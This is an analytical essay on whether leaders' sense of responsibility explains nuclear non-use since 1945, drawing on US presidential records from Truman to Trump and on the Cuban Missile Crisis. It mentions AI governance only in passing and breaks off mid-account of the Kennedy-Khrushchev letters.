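# Can a leader's sense of responsibility in a crisis be relied on to restrain dangerous technology?

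## What the claim says and what would have to be true

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and on Nagasaki three days later. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since, though nine states now have them and some American presidents have considered using them. Scholars call this record non-use and disagree about its causes. Some credit deterrence, arguing that leaders held back because they feared retaliation. Others credit a nuclear taboo, meaning a shared moral prohibition on using the weapons rather than a calculation that using them would not be worthwhile. Another explanation is that the leaders who faced the decision held back because they felt responsible for what would follow.

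A sense of responsibility here means a leader's belief that he or she will personally have caused, and must answer for, what follows from a decision. Restraint means not using, releasing or continuing to develop a dangerous technology despite having the means and some reason to do so. Both definitions cover technologies other than nuclear weapons, so if a sense of responsibility restrained the people who controlled the bomb, one might hope it will also restrain the governments and companies that control advanced artificial intelligence.

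### The claim and its two readings

Dmitry Yakushkin, a former press secretary to the Russian president Boris Yeltsin, made the claim at Harvard in March 2026. He was speaking about the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the two superpowers close to nuclear war. He said John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev were "moved by an enormous sense of responsibility and fear for the world". According to the Harvard Gazette's *Writing us back from the brink*, he had studied the ten letters the two men exchanged during the crisis and concluded that "you can talk yourself out of everything if you put in the effort". That conclusion goes well beyond his evidence, which is that two leaders talked themselves out of one crisis.

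McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, had made a more careful case a generation earlier. In 1988 he published *Danger and Survival*, a history of political choices about the bomb. He told an interviewer for the Los Angeles Times' *A Scholarly Look at War by Ex-Aide to Presidents* that nuclear responsibility "feels very serious" to presidents. He thought all of them come to see it as the most important choice they may have to make, though not the most likely one. He judged that the risk of nuclear war in 1962 had been fairly small because both leaders were so painfully aware of the consequences. He also expected things to improve. Publishers Weekly's 1988 notice of the book gives his view that the risk of all-out nuclear war had fallen with each decade as "the tradition of non-use grows stronger".

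Bundy had watched presidents at close range, which gives some weight to his account of how the decision feels. But he was also judging his own colleagues, and he admitted that on Kennedy he was "not a detached observer". A February 1989 review of the book in The New York Review of Books quotes his view that the deciding factor for a political leader is what a nuclear war would do to "his own country, his own power, and his place in history". Fear for one's country is mostly deterrence, and fear for one's power is self-interest. Only worry about one's place in history, which could also be vanity, comes close to a sense of responsibility.

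Both men conflate two readings of the claim. The historical reading is that a sense of responsibility explains past restraint, so a leader without it would have been more likely to use the weapon in the same position. The predictive reading is that we can rely on responsibility to restrain leaders next time. The historical reading can be true even if the predictive one is false. The leaders who faced the worst crises may have happened to be people who felt responsible for the decision, and the next leader may not be. The next crisis may also leave less time to decide, or involve a weapon that seems less terrible.

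Events this decade have already cast doubt on Bundy's forecast. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, judges that nuclear risk became more salient in the autumn of 2022, when Russian forces faced defeat around Kherson, than at any time since 1962. In May 2026, three months into the US war with Iran, Slovic and McDermott (2026) argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that President Trump shows many of the psychological characteristics that may trigger unwise nuclear use. Yet in 2025 he had told the UN General Assembly, speaking of nuclear weapons, that "we just can't ever use them", which Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, takes as a sign that the nuclear taboo is working. A diagnosis from a distance and a line in a speech are both weak evidence of what a person would do in a crisis. But anyone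 who reads the claim as a prediction needs a reason to expect restraint from this president and from each one after him.

### How a US launch order works

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. This rule, called sole authority, began as a restraint. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, replied that it was not to be released over Japan "without express authority from the President". The National Security Council made the rule formal policy in September 1948. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), President Truman wanted to keep the bomb away from overzealous generals, but the main argument for sole authority today is that one person can decide fast.

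The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) gives the procedure in outline:

1. If warning systems detect an attack, the president joins an emergency conference. The defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other senior officers assess the attack and explain the options.
2. The president picks from a book of prepared war plans. A military aide who is always nearby carries it in a case, the "football". If there is time, the president can ask Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, for a different plan.
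3. The president proves his or her identity with codes from a card, the "biscuit".
4. The order goes to the Pentagon and to Strategic Command, which prepares the chosen weapons and launches them.

A president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's agreement. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, and the advisers in the conference only advise. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. The conference still has some value as a check. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025), a study of every president from Truman to Biden, points out that in practice the conference has to come before any order, which gives advisers a chance to object.

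The time a president has to decide depends on who moves first. A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Some analysts estimate that a president who wants to launch before the warheads land would have less than ten minutes to review the information and options and decide. No rule requires the president to launch in that window. Some US forces would survive a first strike, so the president could "ride out" the attack and respond later, though the country would suffer a catastrophe. The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and a president considering their use in a regional war may have days to decide. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020), who had served on a missile crew, wanted to remove both first use and launch on warning from the president's options.

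### What counts as a nuclear threat

A leader shows restraint only if they had some reason to act, so one who never seriously considered using a nuclear weapon did not show restraint by not using it. Counting the cases in which leaders held back therefore requires knowing when use was a real possibility, and public threats are a poor guide to that.

Perkovich, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, sorts the frightening things leaders say and do about nuclear weapons into four kinds. An allusion is a reminder that one has nuclear weapons and that they do terrible damage. A gesture is a visible change in the nuclear forces that the other side is supposed to notice, such as sending extra submarines to sea. A preparation is a real step towards use, which a government would probably try to hide. An expressed threat is an official statement, backed by gestures or preparations, that use may be imminent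 unless the other side does or stops doing something. There is no clear legal definition of a nuclear threat.

The number of nuclear threats counted depends heavily on the definition. The broadcaster Voice of America found 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024, while Perkovich finds one. In September 2022 Vladimir Putin said that Russia would use "all weapon systems available to us" to defend its territory. US intelligence then told President Biden that the chance of nuclear use was as high as 50 per cent if Russian lines collapsed and Russia's hold on Crimea was in doubt. The American count varies just as much. Bundy wrote that the United States made no nuclear threats between 1962 and 1984. The political scientist Richard Betts counts any official suggestion that nuclear weapons may be used if a dispute does not end acceptably, and he finds at least five American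 cases, including 1973 and 1980. Henry Kissinger, who helped to run the 1973 alert, later said that the government had been far from a decision to go to nuclear war. If so, the 1973 case is very weak evidence about restraint.

Leaders also have good reasons to mislead. In *The terrible dilemmas of leadership in a thermonuclear world*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, the historian Francis Gavin recounts the advice that Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, is supposed to have given Kennedy, which was to decide whether he would ever use nuclear weapons and then never tell anyone. A leader who has privately ruled out using them still gains from seeming willing, because the threat protects allies and may win concessions. Gavin writes "I can argue it either way" about whether Kennedy ever seriously considered using the weapons. These incentives weaken the evidence on both sides of the debate,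 because belligerent talk does not show that a leader came close to using the bomb, and solemn talk about responsibility may also be meant to influence an audience.

### The five conditions

Five conditions must hold for a leader's sense of responsibility to prevent a catastrophe. The historical reading requires the first four in the cases it explains, while the predictive reading requires all five in every case.

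1. The leader recognises that the act could be catastrophic. For all-out nuclear war this is the easiest condition to meet. When officers briefed Richard Nixon on the war plan, the smallest option used 1,750 nuclear weapons, and by one account he was "visibly horrified". Kissinger asked how anyone could rationally decide to kill 80 million people. But the two men responded by asking for smaller options, as Kos and Gibbons show that presidents of both parties did throughout the Cold War. A president who shrinks from killing millions may find a single strike on a military target easier to contemplate. That possibility is current again. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), the Pentagon plans to give tactical weapons and limited strikes a larger place in its guidance, and Elbridge Colby, the official in charge of policy, wants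 to offer the president "credible, rational nuclear options". The head of Strategic Command says that the aim is to deter such strikes by others, and it may work. Recognition can also fail through plain ignorance: the historian Alex Wellerstein argues, in the summary of The Cipher Brief's *The Burden of the Bomb*, that Truman believed the targets of 1945 to be mainly military.

2. The decision is the leader's, and subordinates obey. Responsibility in the Oval Office does nothing if someone else can start the war. Truman did not issue the order to bomb Hiroshima. It went out with the approval of the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff, and Groves later described Truman's part as "one of noninterference". Sole authority closed some of that gap, though a president can reopen it through pre-delegation, which is permission given in advance for commanders to use nuclear weapons in stated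 circumstances without a new order. Subordinates can also shape the choice by writing the menu. Nixon formally called for limited options in January 1974, and the war plan that the military produced in 1976 did not contain them.

3. There is an identifiable moment of choice before the harm. A launch order provides one about as clearly as anything in politics: a named person reads out a code, and before that nothing has exploded. The steps that lead up to it are murkier. A leader who orders a blockade or an air strike may make nuclear war much likelier without ever choosing it, and Perkovich observes that leaders may not know what they will do if their first moves fail. With a technology whose harm builds up through many small decisions by many people, there may be no point at which anyone feels that the catastrophe is theirs to cause.

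4. The duty that the leader feels counts against the act. People who make the claim tend to assume this, and it is far from obvious. Johnson fits the assumption: in a 1964 campaign speech he said that no president can divest himself of the responsibility, and he quoted the proverb that praises the man who is slow to anger. Jimmy Carter does not fit it so neatly. He called sole authority a "sobering duty", wrote that every serious candidate must decide whether he is willing to use nuclear weapons if the country's defence requires it, and added, "I was ready to perform this duty." Carter also prayed that the moment would never come and did what he could to avoid it. He felt the responsibility as keenly as any president, and in the case of a Soviet attack it told him to be ready to fire. American promises to defend allies pull the same way, since a president may feel answerable for abandoning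 them.

5. Restraint holds in every leader who has the means. There are nine nuclear-armed states, and their rules differ. In France the president alone can order a launch, as in the United States. In Russia the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff all have access to the codes, and outsiders do not know whether an order needs all three, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?*. Whatever the rules, one failure anywhere ends the record. Suppose that each serious crisis has a 99 per cent chance of ending in restraint, independently of the others. The chance of getting through fifty such crises without nuclear use is then 0.99 multiplied by itself fifty times, or about 60 per cent.

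## What presidents said and did when nuclear use was considered

### Truman and the third bomb

The army needed no new decision from Truman to bomb Nagasaki. On 25 July 1945 General Thomas Handy, the acting Army chief of staff, had ordered the air forces to drop the first atomic bomb on one of four listed cities after about 3 August. The same order authorised further bombs on those cities "as soon as made ready" (OSTI, *Handy to Spaatz, National Archives (July 25, 1945)*). By 10 August General Groves thought the next bomb, which he had expected on 24 August, could be dropped in the first good weather after the 17th or 18th, according to the Marshall Foundation's *Not to Be Released ... Without Express Authority from the President* (2023).

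Marshall's note that day required the president's approval to use the third bomb, and Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing. His commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of killing another 100,000 people "too horrible" and did not like killing "all those kids". Wellerstein (2018), in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*, treats the note as Truman asserting personal control over the weapon. No other episode in the American record better fits the claim that a sense of responsibility restrains leaders, because the war was still on, another bomb was on its way, and the president gave a moral reason for withholding it.

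The pause was short, though, and Truman gave up almost nothing by waiting because Japan had just offered to surrender. On 14 August, before Japan's final acceptance had arrived, he told the British diplomat John Balfour that he had "no alternative but to order an atomic bomb to be dropped on Tokyo". Balfour reported that he said it sadly. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, reproduced the telegram recording this remark on its blog, Unredacted. The post, *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017), adds that no bomb would be available for another week and that firebombing had already destroyed central Tokyo in March. The surrender arrived a few hours later. National Geographic (2020) judges that a third bomb, and several more, were very likely if the war had lasted a few more days. Truman's horror was real enough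 to make him take control of the weapon, but four days later he was talking about using it on another city.

### Wellerstein's argument

Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, argues that Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb and misunderstood the one decision he did make. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wanted to keep Kyoto, the old capital, off the target list. He won Truman's support by contrasting Kyoto with Hiroshima, and Truman thought he was choosing between a city and a military base. He learned on 8 August that Hiroshima was a city. The next day a second bomb, which he had not known was coming so soon, destroyed much of Nagasaki. In Wellerstein's account, the halt to atomic bombing on 10 August was Truman's first informed decision about the weapon, and he spent the rest of his presidency making sure that nobody would use it again without his approval.

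The best evidence is Truman's own wording. His diary for 25 July describes the target as "a purely military one" and says that he had told Stimson to spare women and children. In *A “purely military” target?*, Wellerstein (2018) traces the phrase through five drafts of a radio speech. Hiroshima is "purely a military base" in the second to fifth drafts, but the speech Truman broadcast on 9 August omits "purely" and replaces the claim to have spared civilians with a wish to avoid killing them "insofar as possible". Between the early drafts and the broadcast, on the morning of 8 August, Stimson had shown him an aerial photograph of the ruined city. The people who chose the targets did not believe that the target was purely military. In May their committee had agreed that any small military target should lie inside a much larger area that the blast could damage.

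Wellerstein calls this reading "highly interpretive" and says it is not conclusive, but most reviewers accept it. John Lauder, a former CIA official writing for The Cipher Brief, finds the case strong because it rests on documents from the time rather than memoirs. He wishes the book had drawn on the political scientist Warner Schilling, who argued that presidents tend to make the smallest decision that keeps their options open. Publishers Weekly called the book "a remarkable act of reading between the lines", which is praise but also describes the risk in Wellerstein's approach. Shepherd Express reports that a rival account by the historian D. M. Giangreco shows Truman knew more about the bomb project before he became president than he let on. Even if so, Truman could have known about the project without knowing what Hiroshima was.

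The argument that Truman influenced later presidents is weaker. The book's web page says that the weight of the misunderstood decision became "the major reason" for non-use since 1945. Wellerstein's own summary, *What You May Not Know About Truman*, calls Truman's attitude only "a major factor", which is much easier to defend. In *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*, the historian Eric Ross is persuaded about 1945 and Korea but points out that the book does not trace Truman's influence into later administrations. Without that, one can credit Truman with keeping the bomb out of use until January 1953 and with leaving his successors a rule about who decides, but not with what they did with the rule.

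The 1945 bombings count against the claim about responsibility whichever historian is right. If Wellerstein is right, Truman did not recognise what the act would do, so the first of the five conditions failed when it mattered most. His sense of responsibility came from having already caused the harm, an experience no later leader has had. If Wellerstein is wrong, Truman knew what the act would do and went ahead anyway.

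Truman's later defence suggests that his sense of responsibility could have led him to use the bomb anyway. In remarks drafted for the Gridiron Club, a society of journalists, in December 1945, he called the bombing "the most terrible decision a man ever had to make" and wrote that he could not help thinking of the women and children. He also wrote that a quarter of a million young Americans were "worth a couple of Japanese cities, and I still think that they were", though Marshall's estimate in June had been in the range of 31,000 casualties. The duty he felt towards his own soldiers outweighed the horror, which is how the fourth condition fails. *Unredacted* also points out that Truman gave himself a bigger part in the decision than the documents support. This would be odd if he felt guilty, and it shows that a leader can feel answerable for an act he barely controlled.

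After the war, Truman's actions on custody of the bombs mostly matched his words. When the military pressed him for access to them in July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, he refused and said that "this isn't a military weapon". But he did not give up the option of using them. The President and the Bomb's *1952 FRUS Staff Study* records that two months later a report to the National Security Council advised the government to make no commitment that would deny it the right to use atomic weapons while no system of international control existed. Horgan (2026), in *Truman, The Bomb and Free Will*, repeats the book's account that Truman told a colleague how hard it was to call for a hydrogen bomb that could kill ten million. He ordered it anyway, mainly because he expected the Soviet Union to build one. Truman felt much the same about using atomic weapons and developing more powerful ones, but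 he showed restraint only over their use.

### Korea under two presidents

Wellerstein's case rests on one man, whereas Kos and Gibbons asked the same questions about every administration in their study. They asked what each president knew about nuclear weapons before taking office, what he thought they were good for, and whether being president changed his mind. They also asked whether and when he considered using them, what he thought of sole authority, and whether the command system had lapses. They knew of no earlier systematic comparison. Their main findings are that presidents were mostly horrified when they saw the plans for total nuclear war, that most Cold War presidents made nuclear threats, and that they tried to avoid nuclear use.

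The Korean War, which began in June 1950, is the hardest test of that pattern, because the United States was losing many men to enemies who had no atomic weapons. Truman began with a show of force, sending B-29 bombers to Britain and then to Guam with bombs that lacked the fissile cores needed for a nuclear explosion. In November he told reporters that there had "always been active consideration" of using the bomb, but immediately added that it was a terrible weapon that should not be used on innocent people. The White House had to explain the same day that he had not authorised its use.

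In April 1951 Truman went further. He put nine complete bombs into Air Force custody on Okinawa, within reach of the war, and gave General Matthew Ridgway "qualified authority" to use nuclear weapons. Ridgway had just replaced Douglas MacArthur, whom Truman had dismissed. According to Ross, Wellerstein explains the transfer as an unspoken bargain in which Truman signalled support for the military and in return could remove a popular general. The need to use the bombs never arose. But the president who most hated the weapon had given officers some control over it after years of keeping it from them, for reasons of domestic politics as well as war.

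Eisenhower took over the Korean War in January 1953, and his council's minutes contain very little of Truman's language. On 11 February he suggested considering tactical atomic weapons against the Kaesong area, a sanctuary of about 28 square miles created by the armistice talks and now full of Chinese and North Korean troops. He thought it "a good target for this type of weapon". The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 131st Meeting of the National Security Council* also records that his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, regretted the "false distinction" between atomic weapons and others. Another record from the Office of the Historian shows that at the end of March the two men agreed completely that "somehow or other the tabu" around these weapons would have to go.

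Eisenhower held back that spring mostly out of calculation. The targets were poor, because the enemy had dug in along a 150-mile front and recent tests had shown that well-entrenched men could survive close to an explosion. The State Department's Paul Nitze told the military that there was "no unshakeable policy barrier" to atomic use in Korea, according to the Office of the Historian, and that the real question was whether the advantages would outweigh the disadvantages. Eisenhower worried about allies, who expected their own countries to be the battlefield in an atomic war. Yet on 13 May he wondered whether atomic weapons might be "cheaper, dollar-wise" than shelling the dugouts with conventional ammunition, according to the Office of the Historian's minutes.

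A week later the Joint Chiefs of Staff presented a plan to widen the war beyond Korea and use the atomic bomb. The council adopted it as a general guide in case the truce talks failed and the United States decided to fight for a military victory. According to the Office of the Historian's account of 20 May, Eisenhower's "one great anxiety" was that Soviet aircraft might attack the nearly defenceless cities of Japan. His concern for another country's civilians can be called a sense of responsibility, but it was also deterrence, and he concluded that any attack should come quickly, before Moscow could intervene.

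The armistice of July 1953 ended the fighting, so nobody knows whether Eisenhower would have carried out the plan. Another record from the Office of the Historian shows that in the autumn he reminded his council they had agreed to use atomic bombs if the other side broke the truce. Those minutes lend some weight to what Wellerstein told Horgan, his friend and colleague, that the United States might have used nuclear weapons in Korea under a president other than Truman. Eisenhower, the next president, had a plan to use them in the same war, and no revulsion at it is recorded. If Wellerstein is right, individual leaders matter a great deal, which supports the claim as an account of the past, at least in Truman's case, but weakens it as a prediction.

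### Dien Bien Phu and the Taiwan Strait

In 1954 a French garrison was under siege at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, and some American officials wanted to relieve it with nuclear weapons. Eisenhower is supposed to have told them they must be crazy. He said the United States could not use "those awful things against the Asians for the second time in ten years". This is the most quoted evidence of his moral restraint, but it seems inconsistent with his wish, a year earlier, to destroy the taboo on nuclear use. Kos and Gibbons say the archives do not show whether he regretted the bombing of Japan, thought this war did not justify nuclear use, or both. They add that the remark raises doubt about how serious he had been in Korea. A simpler explanation is that Dien Bien Phu was a French battle. Refusing to use the bomb there harmed the United States much less than losing a war of its own would have,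 and the phrase about Asians suggests he was thinking of American standing in Asia as well as of the victims.

Within months, Eisenhower's administration was again considering nuclear weapons, this time to stop China from taking Taiwan or Quemoy, a small island just off the Chinese coast. It considered them in the crisis of 1954–55 and again in 1958. The administration prepared targets and discussed them with Taiwan's leaders, and several officials, including Vice President Richard Nixon, made explicit threats. China did not invade. Eisenhower and Nixon concluded that the threats had worked, as Eisenhower already believed they had in Korea. According to Kos and Gibbons, it is unproven that threats worked in Korea, and those in the Taiwan Strait may have had no bearing on China's decision.

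In July 1956, between the two crises, Eisenhower was briefed on what a nuclear war would do to the United States and came out "visibly shaken". He wrote in his diary that after a Soviet attack Americans would be "digging ourselves out of ashes". Two years later, his government was again preparing nuclear targets in China. Eisenhower was horrified by the prospect of war with the Soviet Union, but he did not rule out nuclear strikes on a weaker country.

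### From Nixon's bluff to Trump's threats

Years after he left office, Nixon told Time magazine that he had considered using nuclear weapons four times: to end the Vietnam War, during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, during the Yom Kippur War of October 1973, and over border disputes involving China. "Considered" can mean anything from an idle thought to a drafted order. Kissinger's later comment suggests that the 1973 episode was far from a decision to fight a nuclear war.

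The clearest action came during the Vietnam War, when Nixon raised the alert level of American nuclear forces in October 1969, hoping to frighten Moscow into pressing North Vietnam to negotiate. He had described the idea to his aide H. R. Haldeman as the "Madman Theory", under which Hanoi would come to think that he "might do anything to stop the war". The war continued. Nixon had tried to look irresponsible because he thought it would help him, and he moved real nuclear forces to make the pretence convincing. Francis Gavin, in his essay for Engelsberg Ideas, believes that any American president, except possibly Nixon, would have abolished nuclear weapons with a wave of the hand if he could.

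The Nixon list also casts doubt on one of the stronger claims in the CSIS study, where Kos and Gibbons write that no president has seriously contemplated using nuclear weapons first against another nuclear-armed state. Both the Soviet Union and China had the bomb by Nixon's time, and a nuclear threat in 1973 would almost certainly have been aimed mainly at Moscow. The claim holds only if Nixon did not seriously consider nuclear use in these cases. That may well be true, but it would also mean that he "held back" fewer times.

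There have been far fewer signs since Nixon of presidents seriously considering nuclear use, but threats and signals have continued, even from presidents few people would call reckless. George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein of a "terrible price" if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons. Bill Clinton said it would mean "the end of their country" if North Korea developed and used nuclear weapons. Barack Obama sent two B-2 bombers to drop inert weapons near the Korean coast in 2013.

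Donald Trump stands out for the number of threats he made. In 2017 he threatened North Korea with "fire and fury" and told the UN General Assembly that he might "totally destroy" the country. The following year he boasted on Twitter that his nuclear button was bigger than Kim Jong Un's. Like the others, he did not carry out a nuclear strike, but that is a crude measure of restraint. Kos and Gibbons also cite a 2023 book's claim that in 2017 he talked about using a nuclear weapon against North Korea and blaming another country. This is a single published account of private talk, so it deserves caution. If it is accurate, it is the strongest evidence in the record against the idea that the office itself produces a sense of responsibility, because blaming another country would be a way to avoid answering for the strike.

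### Horror at total war and the wish for smaller options

There is plenty of evidence that the prospect of nuclear war disturbed presidents. After a briefing on nuclear war, Kennedy said, "And we call ourselves the human race." George H. W. Bush asked why the United States needed so many weapons. Obama told an adviser that his 2008 briefing was one of the most sobering experiences of his life. Reagan wrote in his diary in 1983 that the war plan described events that "could lead to the end of civilization", and he thought the people in the Pentagon who believed a nuclear war was winnable were "crazy".

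Yet the same presidents kept asking for smaller options. Kos and Gibbons suspect that they did so partly out of conscience, because a president who must answer for the order would not want to be responsible for millions of deaths. They also say the presidents probably wanted to make American threats more believable. Both motives lead to a more usable weapon. Reagan's guidance of October 1981 even included planning for a protracted nuclear war, two years before he recorded his dismay at where such a war could lead.

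Horror at total war can also restrain a leader from ordering a limited strike, if the leader believes that the strike would lead to total war. A few weeks after the Cuban crisis, Kennedy told the Danish foreign minister that there was "no way to prevent escalation" once anyone used nuclear weapons, and he thought that even tactical ones carried too great a risk of getting out of control. Kos and Gibbons find little evidence that presidents or their close advisers were ever confident that they could control what followed a first use, and think this lack of confidence made them cautious.

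Korea shows what happens when a president is less convinced that nuclear use would escalate. In May 1953 the Soviet arsenal was still small, and Vice President Nixon urged the National Security Council to remember that Moscow would one day have enough bombs to deal the United States a critical blow. Eisenhower thought that a fast enough attack would reduce the danger of Soviet intervention. With escalation apparently manageable, he discussed atomic weapons in terms of targets, ammunition costs and allies. The restraint that people credit to horror therefore depends heavily on whether a leader expects escalation, and a leader whose advisers say a strike will stay limited may feel no horror. As a candidate, Biden rejected the distinction between limited and catastrophic use, saying that "even one nuclear weapon would be catastrophic", but in office he largely kept the existing policy on when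 the United States might use nuclear weapons.

Feeling responsible also led presidents to prepare for nuclear use, which is a problem for the fourth condition. On 6 October 1977 Carter became the first president to take part in a nuclear wargame, which simulated incoming Soviet missiles. Whether he fired back is still classified. Afterwards he seems to have cut the number of people on the secure telephone call, and he asked for the attack options on a single sheet of paper, because in a real attack he would have to be quick. He did this out of conscientiousness, but it made a launch easier and perhaps left fewer people on the line who could object.

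Reagan prepared on a much larger scale. After watching *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, he wrote that the country had to "have a deterrent and see there is never a nuclear war". He pursued the MX, a missile built to carry ten warheads, and a missile defence programme that Soviet leaders saw as cover for an American first strike. He also negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev to reduce the arsenals. His fear of nuclear war led to both the buildup and the negotiations, and an observer in 1981 who knew only of that fear could not have predicted which policy would come next.

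### How far to trust the record

The sources for these cases vary widely in quality. Memoirs and interviews are the weakest, because a former president has a reputation to protect, and they can distort the record in either direction. Truman exaggerated his part in a decision that troubled him. Dulles, by contrast, wrote in Life magazine that Eisenhower had decided in December 1952 to use nuclear weapons against China if it would not agree to end the Korean War. But National Security Council minutes from the following spring show that Eisenhower was still undecided, asking whether the targets were any good and what the allies would say.

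Diaries are better evidence, but their reliability depends on who kept them. Wallace, who recorded Truman's phrase "all those kids" as a listener, had no obvious reason to invent it. Truman's 1948 lecture to the generals comes from the journal of David Lilienthal, who chaired the civilian commission that was then fighting to keep the bombs away from them. He had reason to enjoy the speech and perhaps to make it sound more forceful. Reagan's diary is probably sincere about his feelings on the day, but it doesn't show what he would have ordered with missiles in the air.

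Minutes made at the time are the best of these sources, but they show the least horror at using nuclear weapons. Those present in 1953 may have felt little horror, or the minutes may not have captured it, since a staff member summarising a meeting writes down arguments about allies and ammunition and leaves out a long silence. The minute-taker wrote up the March meeting a week after it took place, and the published texts still have gaps. Even so, the briefings and diaries alone give a more favourable picture of Eisenhower than his own council's papers support.

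Every president since 1948 has had sole authority over nuclear use and none has used the weapon, so the CSIS study also has no group of presidents without that burden to compare them with. Better documents would not fix this. Kos and Gibbons say only that giving one person the decision "appears" to have a sobering effect and "may have supported" the nuclear taboo.

Far less evidence is public about Soviet leaders, and less still about those of China, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. The public record for these countries has no long run of council minutes, few private diaries, and hardly any accounts of how a leader reacted on first seeing the war plan. Khrushchev's letters to Kennedy survive, but he wrote them to influence an opponent. Kos and Gibbons note that after the Cold War it became clear that Moscow had never seriously considered the surprise attack that American planners had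 feared for decades. Soviet leaders may have held back out of responsibility, out of fear of American retaliation, or because they never saw anything to gain.

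## The Cuban Missile Crisis as the main test

Yakushkin and Bundy both used the crisis of October 1962 as evidence, and it is the fairest test of their arguments. Kennedy and Khrushchev each had nuclear weapons, advisers who urged force, and something to lose by giving way. Historians also have private records from both sides, including Kennedy's tapes of his meetings and an aide's notes of Khrushchev's. The crisis proper lasted thirteen days, from 16 October, when Kennedy learned that there were Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, to 28 October, when Khrushchev agreed to remove them. Khrushchev's decision to send the missiles, which caused the crisis, came five months earlier.

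### From the deployment to the blockade

Khrushchev decided in May 1962 to send the missiles. The idea was his own, according to Morgan's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (2023), a survey of six decades of writing on the crisis. His foreign minister warned that it would cause a political explosion in the United States, and his deputy Anastas Mikoyan openly opposed it. Khrushchev did not ask his intelligence analysts how Washington would react. In Morgan's view, Khrushchev mainly wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion and narrow the large American lead in long-range missiles. He also needed a political success and resented the fifteen American Jupiter missiles in Turkey.

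A sense of obligation to an ally therefore helped push Khrushchev towards the risk. His son Sergei, in American Heritage's *How My Father and President Kennedy Saved The World* (2002), compares Cuba to West Berlin, since a power that failed to defend such a place would lose its credibility with every other ally. This motive was as much about prestige as duty. On 4 September, Kennedy tried to deter Khrushchev by warning that "the gravest issues" would arise if offensive weapons appeared in Cuba. Khrushchev responded by adding nuclear warheads for short-range missiles, for use against an invading army.

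An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October. Kennedy gathered a group of advisers, the ExComm. According to Unredacted, they began with five options: do nothing, apply diplomatic pressure, bomb the missiles, invade, or blockade the island. They rejected doing nothing almost at once, though not because of the missiles' military value. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, told the group that he saw "a domestic political problem" rather than a military one. Kennedy's own warning had limited his choices. *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* (Bernstein, 2012) quotes him on 16 October wishing that he had said "we don't care" a month earlier. Because he had said the opposite, he thought that inaction would increase the risks.

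Kennedy at first favoured an air strike. By 19 October he had doubts, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff pressed him to use force. General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force called a blockade "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich" and was sure that Moscow would not retaliate. Kennedy thought LeMay was completely wrong, and told two aides that if he did what the chiefs wanted, "none of us will be alive later to tell them they were wrong".

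At a meeting two days later, the general who would have run the air strike admitted that he could not promise to destroy every missile. *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be*, a 2012 essay for the Cold War International History Project by Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, describes McNamara's notes from the meeting. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, opposed the strike there because it resembled Pearl Harbor and because the Soviet response could "lead to general nuclear war".

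On 22 October Kennedy announced a blockade on television, calling it a quarantine because a blockade was legally an act of war. The blockade would kill fewer people than an air strike, give Khrushchev time to think, and still allow a strike later. Worry about the consequences clearly helped persuade Kennedy to reject his military advisers' advice, but so did the news that a strike might not work.

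The ExComm gave little attention to private diplomacy, a safer option. Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, urged Kennedy on 18 October to try it first, since force would still be possible if it failed. Bernstein finds that nobody in the ExComm pushed hard for this, and that nobody explicitly asked what Kennedy owed to people outside the United States. The sociologist David Gibson, whose study of the tapes Morgan summarises, argues that the group agreed on a blockade partly because it stopped talking about some of the dangers. One danger was that if the blockade failed, the Americans might have to bomb missiles that were by then ready to fire.

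### Ten letters and a secret trade

Kennedy and Khrushchev each wrote five letters. The first went to Moscow on the evening of Kennedy's television speech, after he had chosen the blockade over the strike, so the letters could not have influenced that choice.

The early letters were mostly about blame. On 22 October 1962, Kennedy wrote that he feared Moscow would misjudge American "will and determination". Khrushchev replied on 23 October that the blockade was a serious threat to peace, and the next day he wrote that it "pushes mankind toward the abyss of a world nuclear-missile war". Kennedy concluded that Soviet ships would try to break through, but Khrushchev had already ordered them to turn back when he sent the letter. They turned more than 500 nautical miles from the blockade line, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010), so the famous confrontation at sea did not happen.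 In his letter of 25 October, Kennedy returned to the "most explicit assurances" Moscow had given that it was sending no offensive weapons.

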